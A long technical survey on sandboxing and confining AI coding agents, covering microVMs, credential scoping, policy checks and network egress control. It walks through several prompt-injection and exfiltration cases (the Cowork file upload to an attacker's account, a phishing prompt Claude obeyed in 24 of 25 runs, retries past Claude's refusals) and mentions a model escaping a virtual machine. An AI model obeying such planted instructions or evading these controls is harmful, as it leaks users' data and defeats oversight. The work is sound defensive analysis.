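MicroVM platforms depend on snapshots even more than the containers Sivaraman and colleagues used. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on microVM memory, explains that an ordinary process can start quickly as a copy of another, whereas every microVM needs its own virtual processors, disk and network interface. Sharing a snapshot among several customers creates a risk. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) stress in *Nanvix* that a shared snapshot must contain no customer's code or anything that code has influenced, and that the guest must renew its source of random numbers after each restore. Without that renewal, two machines could generate the same secret keys.

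Once code is running, gVisor tends to slow it the most. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly zero for pure computation and a factor of two for simple system calls, but up to 10–200 times for work that constantly opens and closes files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers agents in healthcare, found the slowdown acceptable because gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to answer. That reasoning fits an agent that mostly waits for its model, but a coding agent does more local work. In 144 coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, tool calls and start-up took 55–60% of the total time, so slow file access could be noticeable on the company server.

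Isolation tools also have compatibility limits. gVisor does not implement every system call, so some programs fail in it. Firecracker and Kata need the processor's virtualisation features, which many rented cloud machines do not provide. According to *Goldilocks Isolation*, renting a whole physical server from Amazon to get these features cost more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest ordinary machine. Sandlock does not need these features, but it requires Linux kernel 6.12 or later.

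### Memory and the number of agents on one machine

A company that runs many agents usually runs out of memory before processor capacity. Huang and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek's servers can run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. About 90% of these sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Its memory stays occupied while it waits. *AgentCgroup* found a baseline of about 185 MB per coding agent, with bursts during tool calls that reached 15.4 times the average.

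MicroVMs increase memory use because the host and guest may each keep a copy of the same file data, and because the guest does not automatically return memory to the host when a tool exits. DeepSeek's engineers let microVMs share one copy of the file data, which cut peak memory by 40.2% in a test but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%.

*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) addresses the memory that stays occupied while an agent waits. The harness's memory is idle during a model call but will be needed again, while a finished tool's memory will not. The guest kernel mixes the two, so the host cannot easily distinguish memory that is still useful. Tide gives the harness one separate region of memory and each substantial tool call another. A small program called Anchor runs outside these regions and makes the model and tool calls on the harness's behalf, so it can detect when each call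 begins and ends. During a long model call, Anchor has the host move the harness's memory to disk. Once a tool has exited and its output is safe, Anchor has the host discard that tool's region.

Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six tasks in Firecracker with three coding agents:

| Agent | Reduction in host memory | Increase in harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
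| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

The reductions exclude memory already in use when each replay began, so the saving on a whole microVM would be smaller. There was only one recorded run per task and agent. Tide also adds a channel for the guest to send requests to the hypervisor, which slightly enlarges the interface that microVMs are designed to keep small.

A common compromise is to put several containers inside one virtual machine. DeepSeek does this, so a crash like the one the text search caused should take down one virtual machine rather than the whole server. This setup suits agents that belong to the same customer, since the containers still share a kernel. Segarra and colleagues note that a virtual machine of fixed size wastes any resources its containers don't use, while enlarging one on demand adds more than 80 milliseconds of delay.

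### A microVM on a developer's Mac

Developers who run an agent on their own computer face fewer density problems, but many use no boundary. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% ran them in a sandbox and 51.5% had never done so. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandbox use among all developers is probably lower. Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight complained about networking, eight about having to set up their tools again, seven about sharing files and only four about slowness.

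SideKernel is Prasakis's attempt to remove those obstacles on macOS. A monitor built on Apple's Virtualization framework starts a microVM with a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. A program inside the microVM mounts the folder in which the user started it and forwards network ports to the Mac. After the first login, the agent's credentials for its model stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. Any other file enters the microVM only if the user approves it. The design assumes the agent is hostile and has full administrator rights inside the microVM.

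SideKernel and the commercial Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, while three open-source alternatives passed 12 each. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and a pass means only that a feature exists. The study did not measure start-up time or memory, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Since the guest runs Linux, an agent inside it cannot test native Mac applications.

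### Anthropic's three product designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent must reach and who supervises it.

In the claude.ai chat product, Claude writes and runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. The container protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. No code runs on the user's computer, so the agent cannot work directly on files stored there.

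Claude Code runs on the user's machine because it has to work on files there. It first relied on the user to approve every write, command and network connection. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and write to the current project's folder, but they have no network access by default. The sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. A privileged process outside the sandbox still decides whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive instruction or a careless approval can cause a command to run outside it.

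Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. Its first version ran the whole agent inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the workspace folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. No process outside the virtual machine could grant a command an exception to this isolation.

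Under this arrangement, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the harness to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It judges the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections the agent's code can use. That seems right for the code, but the harness handles text from untrusted sources, and any flaw in it would now be in a program running directly on the user's system.

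Anthropic also moved the local tool servers from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed access to other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software users install, and company administrators decide which ones to allow. Moving the tool servers probably matters more for security than moving the harness, because a tool server on the host can do things for the agent that the virtual machine would have prevented.

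### Which files cross the boundary

Mounted folders are usually the largest opening in the boundary between the agent and the host. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode protects against a mistaken delete command, but the agent can still overwrite a file's contents. Company administrators can also limit which folders users may mount.

Credentials stored in a read-only folder can still leak, so Anthropic advises removing them first or copying in only the source files the agent needs. If the agent has to change files, an overlay file system can store the changes in a separate layer for the user to inspect and then apply or discard. Sandlock has a similar feature. On the company server, the engineer could give her agent the login code this way and check its edits before they reached the build system.

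A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and a link inside a permitted folder may point outside it. The software that checks access must therefore follow the link and test whether the real location is permitted. If it tests the link's own location instead, the agent can reach files that nobody meant to share.

Some files in a project also change how the agent behaves. They may list commands for the harness to run at certain moments, or tools for it to start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed such files before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. The consent prompt came too late, so code from an untrusted project could run on the user's machine. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs the project's settings.

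The same files are a danger after consent, because the harness often runs the commands in them outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit them can arrange for code to run on the host later. This is why NVIDIA's security team puts configuration files among the three controls it considers mandatory for coding agents:

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Mandatory |
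| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended |
| Sandbox the whole development program and everything it starts, under its own user account if possible | Recommended |
| Give the sandbox a separate kernel through virtualisation | Recommended |
| Ask the user every time an action would break an isolation rule, not just the first time | Recommended |
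| Supply secrets only when needed, without showing them to the agent | Recommended |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes so that code and secrets do not build up in them | Recommended |

A user may approve some exceptions to the rule on writes outside the workspace, but not for files the company has listed as sensitive. The rule has no exceptions for configuration files, so the user has to edit them by hand.

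NVIDIA chose its mandatory controls to stop the most serious attacks that begin with prompt injection. The division between mandatory and recommended controls makes sense for that purpose but suits the company server less well. NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but without that block the agent can read the database password and the cloud credentials, and only the network rules prevent a leak. A separate kernel is also optional, which is harder to justify now that a model has broken out of an ordinary virtual machine. Both controls should be required when the agent runs beside a sensitive workload.

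### Standard components, custom components and the data inside

Anthropic found that the standard components in its three products (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) were dependable. The failures were in parts it had built itself: Claude Code's handling of project settings and a custom proxy for Cowork that let files leave through a permitted destination. Anthropic's explanation is that widely used components have survived years of attacks that no company could reproduce for its own code.

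This is good evidence for using standard components, but it comes from one company's experience and does not show that they are safe from every agent. The virtual machine that failed in Trail of Bits' test also consisted of standard components, and the attacker was a model told to escape. Trail of Bits concludes that operators need rapid security updates and software with a small attack surface, and should limit how long an agent can work in one environment.

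Even a perfect boundary would not protect data that someone places inside it. When the proxy failed, Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed, and the leaked files were ones the user had shared. If the engineer moves her agent to a separate physical machine and copies the customer database there to reproduce a bug, the agent can read, alter or delete every record in the copy. The original database is safe from alteration, but the customers' names and addresses are no more private than before. A copy with invented customers would let her reproduce most bugs without exposing real customers' data.

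## Limiting the agent's credentials and permitted actions

Isolating the engineer's agent does not limit what it can do with a valid credential, such as a token. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission, often without checking who is presenting it. If she moves the agent into a microVM but gives it an administrator's token for the company's cloud account so that it can deploy its fixes, the agent can still delete the customer database's backups and change anything else there that an administrator can.

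The company therefore also has to limit which credentials the agent can use and what it can do with them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The engineer's agent already handles tasks outside that limit, so she depends even more on the controls the guidance recommends.

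### Five controls on one request

The company can start by giving the agent its own identity. Under the guidance, each agent has its own cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a register of approved agents, and services refuse any agent or key not listed there. The company can then tell the agent's actions from the engineer's in its logs, and can disable the agent without locking her out. However, a separate identity does not reduce the agent's power if its account still has administrator privileges.

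Task-scoped credentials permit only the operations and resources that one task needs, and they expire when the task ends. For high-impact actions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials only at the moment of use. If the agent itself misbehaves, the limit on scope matters more than the limit on time, because it could delete backups in seconds, before even a 15-minute token expires. Expiry mainly helps against someone who steals a token and tries to use it later.

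A credential proxy keeps credentials away from the agent. It runs outside the agent's sandbox, receives requests without credentials, adds the right credential to each and forwards them. An ordinary proxy cannot read or change encrypted requests, and Anthropic describes two solutions. The company can write a tool whose server, outside the sandbox, makes the authenticated request for the agent. Or the proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic, add the credential and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's machine to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so the company may have to redirect their traffic at the network level. A proxy does not limit what a credential permits, so if it adds an administrator's token to every request, the agent can still delete backups.

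Read-only access is a sensible default, with write permission added for particular tasks. Read-only access prevents direct changes but can still be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's.

Finally, a policy check outside the model must compare every proposed action with a set of rules before the action takes place. If the system checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer applies.

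The engineer's agent might use all five controls when it needs a customer's order to reproduce a bug:

1. The engineer assigns the bug, and the company's identity service gives the agent's own account a token for the task. The token lasts 30 minutes and works only with the tool that looks up orders.
2. The agent asks the tool for order 4817 and presents the token.
3. A policy program outside the microVM checks that the token is current, that the engineer may see this order and that the bug report mentions it.
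4. A proxy replaces the token with the password of a database account that can only read the orders table.
5. The database checks that account's permissions and returns the order. The log records the agent, the engineer and the request.

If the model next tries to delete the order, the policy program blocks the request. If an error in the policy lets the request through, the database rejects it because the agent's account is read-only. The confinement problem remains, since the agent could still copy the customer's address into a public bug report.

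### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (October 2026) combines similar controls in a design for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers across clusters of machines. The paper covers agents that help operate a cluster by reading logs, restarting services and proposing changes. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection can direct everything the agent does next, so every control has to work whatever the model does.

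The design addresses ten threats. Text in a log may divert the agent from its task (goal hijack), or the agent may misuse a legitimate tool, for example by reducing the running copies of a production service to zero. The agent may use its own broad permissions on behalf of a user who has fewer (the confused deputy problem). An outsider may alter a tool the agent relies on, or get the agent to run hostile code or send out secrets. False information may persist in the agent's memory, the agent may repeat a failed repair until it makes an outage worse, and one agent may impersonate another. The company may be unable to trace an action to the person who requested it.

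Seven technical layers address these threats:

| Layer | Main controls | Threats it chiefly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent, with short-lived tokens | Confused deputy, untraceable actions |
| Authorisation and admission | Narrow roles, and rules on the content of each change | Goal hijack, tool misuse, confused deputy |
| Execution isolation | gVisor or Kata Containers for code the agent writes | Hostile code |
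| Network | Outgoing connections only to listed destinations | Leaked secrets |
| Tool mediation | A gateway that checks each tool call and its arguments | Goal hijack, tool misuse, altered tools, runaway repairs, impersonation, untraceable actions |
| Data and secrets | Credentials kept with the tools, and a recorded source for each memory | Goal hijack, leaked secrets, false memories |
| Runtime detection | Monitoring of system calls and logs, and a way to disable the agent | Hostile code, runaway repairs |

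An additional governance layer covers approval by a person and caps on how many changes an agent can make.

In this design, the agent cannot contact the API server, the component that handles every change to the cluster. It sends its requests to the gateway, which forwards the permitted ones to tool servers that hold the credentials. Roles are read-only by default and also exclude some kinds of read access. For example, an agent that could read stored secrets could use them to gain further privileges.

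Kubernetes roles cannot distinguish between cutting a service from ten copies to five and cutting it to none. The paper therefore adds rules to the API server that examine the content of each change. The sample rules bar agents from deleting workloads or reducing them to zero copies, since either could take down a production system. They also bar agents from changing workloads in the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes itself or the agents. An agent that considers a deletion necessary must propose it in a code repository for a person to review. The API server enforces these rules even if somebody steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway.

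Other measures stop agents from loosening their own controls. The agents' roles do not cover the objects that define permissions, and a separate team manages the link between each agent's account and its cloud permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

The sample rules need adjustment before anyone relies on them. They apply only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster, but in the full design the tool servers make the changes from another part. According to the paper's list of components, the rules should match accounts in both, so a company that copied the sample unchanged would probably leave out the tool servers' accounts, which matter most. The sample gateway policy also refuses restarts in development, which the paper's own scheme allows without approval, but this mismatch only blocks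 useful work. Podala Narasimha acknowledges the general problem that the design produces many separate policies, and a company has to test whether they agree.

Most of the components already exist, but the combination is a proposal. The paper matches threats to layers and works through four attacks without running them. In one, a log entry contains an instruction to reduce a checkout service to zero copies. To succeed, the attack has to get past the separation between the log-reading and planning agents, then the gateway, then the API server. Nobody has measured how often such attacks would succeed or how much the layers would slow the agent. The paper leaves those experiments to future work, including one that would switch off the upper layers to test whether the lower ones work independently.

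### Tests of enforced permissions

Researchers have measured policy checks in simpler settings. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between an agent and its tools. Each rule in the policy names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

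Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy, P, permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on a chat service, so the model proposes a new policy, P′, that adds tools to read email and post to the chat. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows no new calls. Any addition needs approval. A hostile email might lead the model to propose permission to message an outsider, but that permission would not take effect without approval.

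*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and the agents cannot change them. SEAgent labels each tool with properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether it returns unverified outside content. During a task, it records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. One rule blocks any path from unverified outside content to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. SEAgent does not have to recognise hostile text to apply this rule, but the rule can also block harmless work.

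Both groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material that an agent reads during banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Shi and colleagues also used Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other scenarios, and Ji and colleagues used InjecAgent, which has 80 tools.

| Framework | Benchmark | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
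| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent, nine types of attack | 7.19–80.00% | 0% |

Progent's figures come from tests that simulated a careless user by automatically approving every addition to the policy, so they show that the policies worked well even when nobody reviewed the additions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Progent had little effect on how often the agents completed their tasks. The main tests used GPT-4o, an older model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

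*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's text output, that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that hostile tool results could lead the system to relax its rules. The solver resolves the last objection only if someone rejects the bad additions.

SEAgent has the opposite default and allows any action that no rule forbids. A missing rule or a wrong label therefore leaves an action open, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The 0% results in the tests depend on labels that a model assigned and people corrected. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them. SEAgent might also stop an overzealous agent, but the tests did not measure that.

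The paper's finding that SEAgent causes no noticeable loss of usability is hard to reconcile with its results on tasks that need two tools. On API-Bank, a set of everyday tool tasks, the agent made the correct calls more often with SEAgent than without it when a task needed one tool (74.7% against 70.3%), but less often when it needed two (71.3% against 79.3%). SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before making a sensitive change. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, overall correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. Average times rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. Teams of agents did better with SEAgent on another benchmark, but the researchers had left out the labels and rules because the tools were simulated, so that result is weak evidence of how enforcement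 affects useful work.

Ji and colleagues also show why a policy has to check arguments as well as tool names. They tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads outside text. In a simulated smart home, CaMeL followed the planned sequence but granted access to the wrong guest, because it did not protect the value that identified the guest. Podala Narasimha recommends separating planning from reading in the same way for Kubernetes, so a company that follows this advice still needs the gateway to check arguments.

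These results apply only partly to the company server. The benchmarks mostly involve narrow tools, such as one that sends an email, whereas a coding agent can put a whole program into a single shell command. Checking the command's text is not a reliable way to predict what that program will do. The evidence supports policy checks on the tools for looking up orders and deploying fixes, but the shell still needs a sandbox.

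### How permissions grow

An agent that starts with narrow permissions may gain broader ones over time. Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, describes how an agent inherits the access of each system it connects to, and how developers connect it to new tools to solve immediate problems. Broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access, and few people revisit it once the agent works. The engineer's agent might start with access to the login code, gain access to the build system because a test needs it, and later receive cloud credentials so that it can deploy at night. Each addition seems reasonable, but nobody reviews the agent's combined access.

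A theft in August 2025 showed the danger of such access. Customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, had connected it to Salesforce, which manages customer records, through OAuth tokens. These tokens let one service act in another without the user's password. According to The Record, investigators found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June and later took the customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data, which they then searched for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

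The attackers obtained Drift's stored tokens without needing to manipulate its model. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said that a single stolen token had given the attackers access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. A credential proxy keeps credentials away from agents but collects them in one place, so it carries a similar risk. Narrow permissions limited part of the damage. The attackers also used stolen tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, but Larsen and colleagues found that these tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

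Kovalsky writes that the attackers took data from more than 700 organisations. That number appears to come from Larsen, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", which is a count of possible victims rather than confirmed thefts. Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers, and The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms the theft but gives no total. Kovalsky's remark that nobody had to breach Drift also conflicts with the investigators' findings.

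### Whose permissions an agent should use

An agent can act under its own identity or with the permissions of the person it works for. The choice affects what the agent can do and who appears in the logs as responsible.

The Australian Signals Directorate favours a distinct identity for each agent. This would let the company give the agent far less access to its server than the engineer has. A distinct identity also suits an agent that responds to an alert at night, when there may be no user whose permissions it could borrow. The danger is that several people may share an agent whose permissions exceed their own. The guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

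If the agent uses the requester's permissions instead, the employee who cannot delete the logs directly cannot delete them through the agent either. But a person's permissions usually cover far more than one task. An agent working for the engineer could again read the database password and edit the build scripts, and the logs might not show whether she or the agent had done so.

Podala Narasimha proposes using both. The agent keeps its own identity, and a gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tool then allows only actions that the user and the agent are each permitted to take. If the engineer can read and change every order but the agent can only read them, she can only read orders through the agent. A colleague with no access to orders can't read them through the agent either.

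This is probably the best default for work that a person requests, but it cannot stop a prompt injection from triggering an action that both the user and the agent are allowed to take. There is also no standard way to pass along the user's identity when one agent delegates work to another, and work started by an automatic alert has no user to identify.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not settled the matter either. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was open for comment from February 5 to April 2. In its announcement, NIST (2026) asked how organisations should identify and authorise agents, and how they can later prove which agent took an action. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback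 on a rolling basis.

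## Controlling network access

Even with narrow credentials, the engineer's agent can send a customer's address to any destination its network connection can reach. The company can limit this with egress control, in which software outside the agent restricts which network destinations the agent may contact. Egress control keeps stolen data from leaving and stops an intruder from opening a remote session on the machine. NVIDIA considers it one of three mandatory controls.

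The rule is reliable only if the agent has no other route to the network. In the hardened container Anthropic describes, the agent's code has no network connection, only a socket that leads to a proxy on the host. The proxy applies the rules, and a program that ignores the proxy can't connect. Name lookups, which turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address, can also carry data out, so NVIDIA advises restricting them to trusted servers.

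### From no network to the open internet

| Level | Work it permits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Editing and testing code with software already installed | Files the agent can change, and any service it reaches by another route |
| Cached content only | Reading stored copies of documentation and other web pages | Hostile text in the copies, and outdated information |
| Approved destinations through an inspecting proxy | Chosen functions of chosen services, such as downloading from one project | Whatever the permitted requests can carry, and mistakes in the proxy's rules |
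| Approved destinations by name | Installing packages and fetching code | Everything that any listed service can do |
| Open internet | Any online research or service | Any hostile page, and any destination for stolen data |

OpenAI's Codex runs commands without network access by default. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that this prevents commands from directly uploading anything they can read, but also from downloading the packages a project needs. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts first install software with full internet access, and the agent then starts work offline. An offline agent can still cause harm later, for instance by altering an installed package that the user's editor then runs outside the sandbox.

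Companies should also test that a sandbox set to block all network access actually does so. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox software that failed to enforce the network restriction when the list of approved destinations was empty. Anyone who chose this setting, the strictest available, could therefore have had no network protection until Anthropic released a patch.

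An agent that uses cached content reads stored copies of web pages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's web search by default uses an index that OpenAI maintains. This search sends no request to the site itself, so the site's owner cannot receive data that way or change what the agent reads during the session. The stored page may still contain hostile instructions, and OpenAI advises users to treat it as untrusted.

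A list of approved destinations lets an agent do more, but the filter usually checks only hostnames. The proxy in Anthropic's sandbox relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, so it can also check the page, the type of request and the account. Rules more specific than a hostname can be useful even if they don't check the account. For example, GitHub lets administrators limit its Copilot agent to one project's folder on a package server.

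OpenAI's cloud service can also limit an agent to request types meant for reading. This is a weak guarantee, since *LLM WikiLeaks* (Navi, Feldman and Nassi, 2026) analysed 14,591 edits that agents made to public wikis under such a limit. Even a genuine read request can carry data in its URL.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could contact any site. The agent summarised web pages containing hidden instructions, with sensitive data already in its context. In 480 runs, it sent data out about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of these leaks because the summary looked normal. Defences in the prompt helped little, while network controls such as lists of approved sites were considerably more effective. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so the 89% rate is weak evidence about current products. The weakness of checking only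 the answer should apply more widely, because the leak happens before the answer appears.

### An approved destination is a grant of capability

Anthropic used to think of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address lets the agent use every function available there, including ones unrelated to its task.

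If an approved service stores data for many customers, the agent could put the company's data where an outsider can collect it. Docker gives github.com as an example, because approving it permits access to everything users publish there. If an approved service fetches addresses on request, the agent can use it to contact unapproved sites.

OpenAI's preset allowlist for common software dependencies has about 70 entries, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. A developer who selects it to install a package also approves large services where outsiders can hold accounts. For the company server, a safer entry would allow one package server and only the functions the agent needs to download from it. Before approving a broader service, the engineer should find out who else can have an account on it and whether it will contact other addresses.

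### The phishing exercise

Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, described earlier, shows what can happen when no such rule blocks an unfamiliar destination. The employee received the prompt in an email asking for help, and the instruction to send out the Amazon cloud credentials was buried among the prompt's setup steps. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

Because the instruction came from the user, Claude's model-level defences had no conflict to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. The result is also far worse than Claude's record on ordinary tests. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic does not say which model it used in the exercise, but the source of the instruction probably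 explains much of the difference.

Either the network rule or the file rule that Anthropic recommended afterwards would have stopped the theft. But with only the network rule, Claude could still have used the credentials at any cloud service on the approved list, and it could have sent out other files if only the file rule had been in place.

Claude Code's sandbox approves no destinations in advance, but by default it requests the user's approval when a command needs a new one. An employee who already trusted the prompt might well have given it. Administrators can instead block unlisted destinations without giving the user that choice. If the sandbox leaves credential files readable, as the defaults described earlier did, administrators also need to deny access to those files explicitly.

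The investigation created a further risk because Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat service, which some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, staff added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The Cowork file disclosure

Cowork's code ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved destinations, but files still left it. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork needed it to work. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's shared folder could make Claude upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

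*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a matching attack, though Anthropic does not name the party that reported the problem. PromptArmor published it two days after Cowork's release, and Willison (2026) linked to it on January 14 under the same title. In the demonstration, a document with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers reached the attacker's account without anyone approving the upload. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records in a separate test.

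The weakness predates Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a security blog post, reports the same gap in the code-execution feature of Claude's chat product. On October 25, 2025, Anthropic closed the vulnerability report within an hour as outside the scope of its security programme, but said five days later that this had been a mistake. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic still had not fixed the problem when Cowork launched.

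Anthropic says its model-level defences had nothing unusual to catch. The upload used a normal function at a trusted address, and Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This explanation is convincing for the network traffic but less convincing for the model, because Embrace The Red found that Claude refused many versions of the hostile instructions as suspicious before one worked reliably. The model's defences therefore caught some attempts, but an attacker could keep trying.

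Anthropic fixed the problem with an inspecting proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to the API only if it carries the token issued for that session, so Claude can no longer upload files to someone else's account. Embrace The Red had proposed essentially this rule in October. The proxy also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. It has to run near the agent because Anthropic's servers cannot determine where a request began. But because it runs inside the virtual machine, code that took over the whole machine might be able to switch it off.

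Restricting file access could have reduced the loss but not prevented it. The user could have protected documents unrelated to the task by sharing a smaller folder, but Claude still needed to read the documents the task required.

### Indirect reach

An agent with no internet access can still affect the outside world through an internal service that has it. Under Lampson's confinement rule, any program that a confined program calls must be either confined too or trustworthy. A company therefore has to trace what each permitted service can contact on the agent's behalf, and what those services can contact in turn.

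Commercial products leave some network paths open even at their strictest settings. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a level called "None" for Claude Code's cloud sessions, but a session at that level can still contact Anthropic's API and, through a separate proxy, GitHub. Connectors to other services also bypass the list of approved destinations because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. *Internet Access*, from the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, gives the lowest level as "Connections access only". Anthropic says that web search in Cowork runs outside the sandbox, so the list of approved destinations does not apply to it. GitHub says that its Copilot firewall covers neither separate tool servers nor setup steps.

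Suppose the engineer moves her agent into a microVM and blocks its direct internet access, except for a proxy that leads to the model provider. The agent's connections might then look like this:

```
AGENT       COMPANY SERVICES                   BEYOND THEM

agent ----> inspecting proxy ----------------> model provider
  |                                                 :
  |                                                 :...> web search
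  |
  +-------> package mirror ..................> public package sites
  |
  +-------> code repository ...> build system ...> customers' computers
  |
  +-------> bug tracker .....................> email to customers
  |
  +-------> order-lookup tool ...............> customer database
  |
  +-------> cloud credential address ........> company's cloud account

---->   connection the agent makes, directly or through its proxy
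....>   INDIRECT PATH: another service acts on the agent's request,
        changes or credentials
```

The engineer can narrow each indirect path separately:

| Indirect path | What could happen | Rule that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search terms carry data out, and hostile text comes back | Turn search off or use cached results |
| Package mirror | The mirror fetches an outside address for the agent | Serve only stored packages and block the mirror's own outgoing connections |
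| Build system | It runs the agent's changes with its own network access and ships them to customers | Require review before a build, and restrict the build system's connections |
| Bug tracker | It emails the agent's text to people outside the company | Turn off automatic email for the agent's comments |
| Order-lookup tool | It brings customer records into the session | Return only the order that the bug report concerns |
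| Cloud credential address | The agent obtains the server's cloud permissions | Block the address from the microVM |

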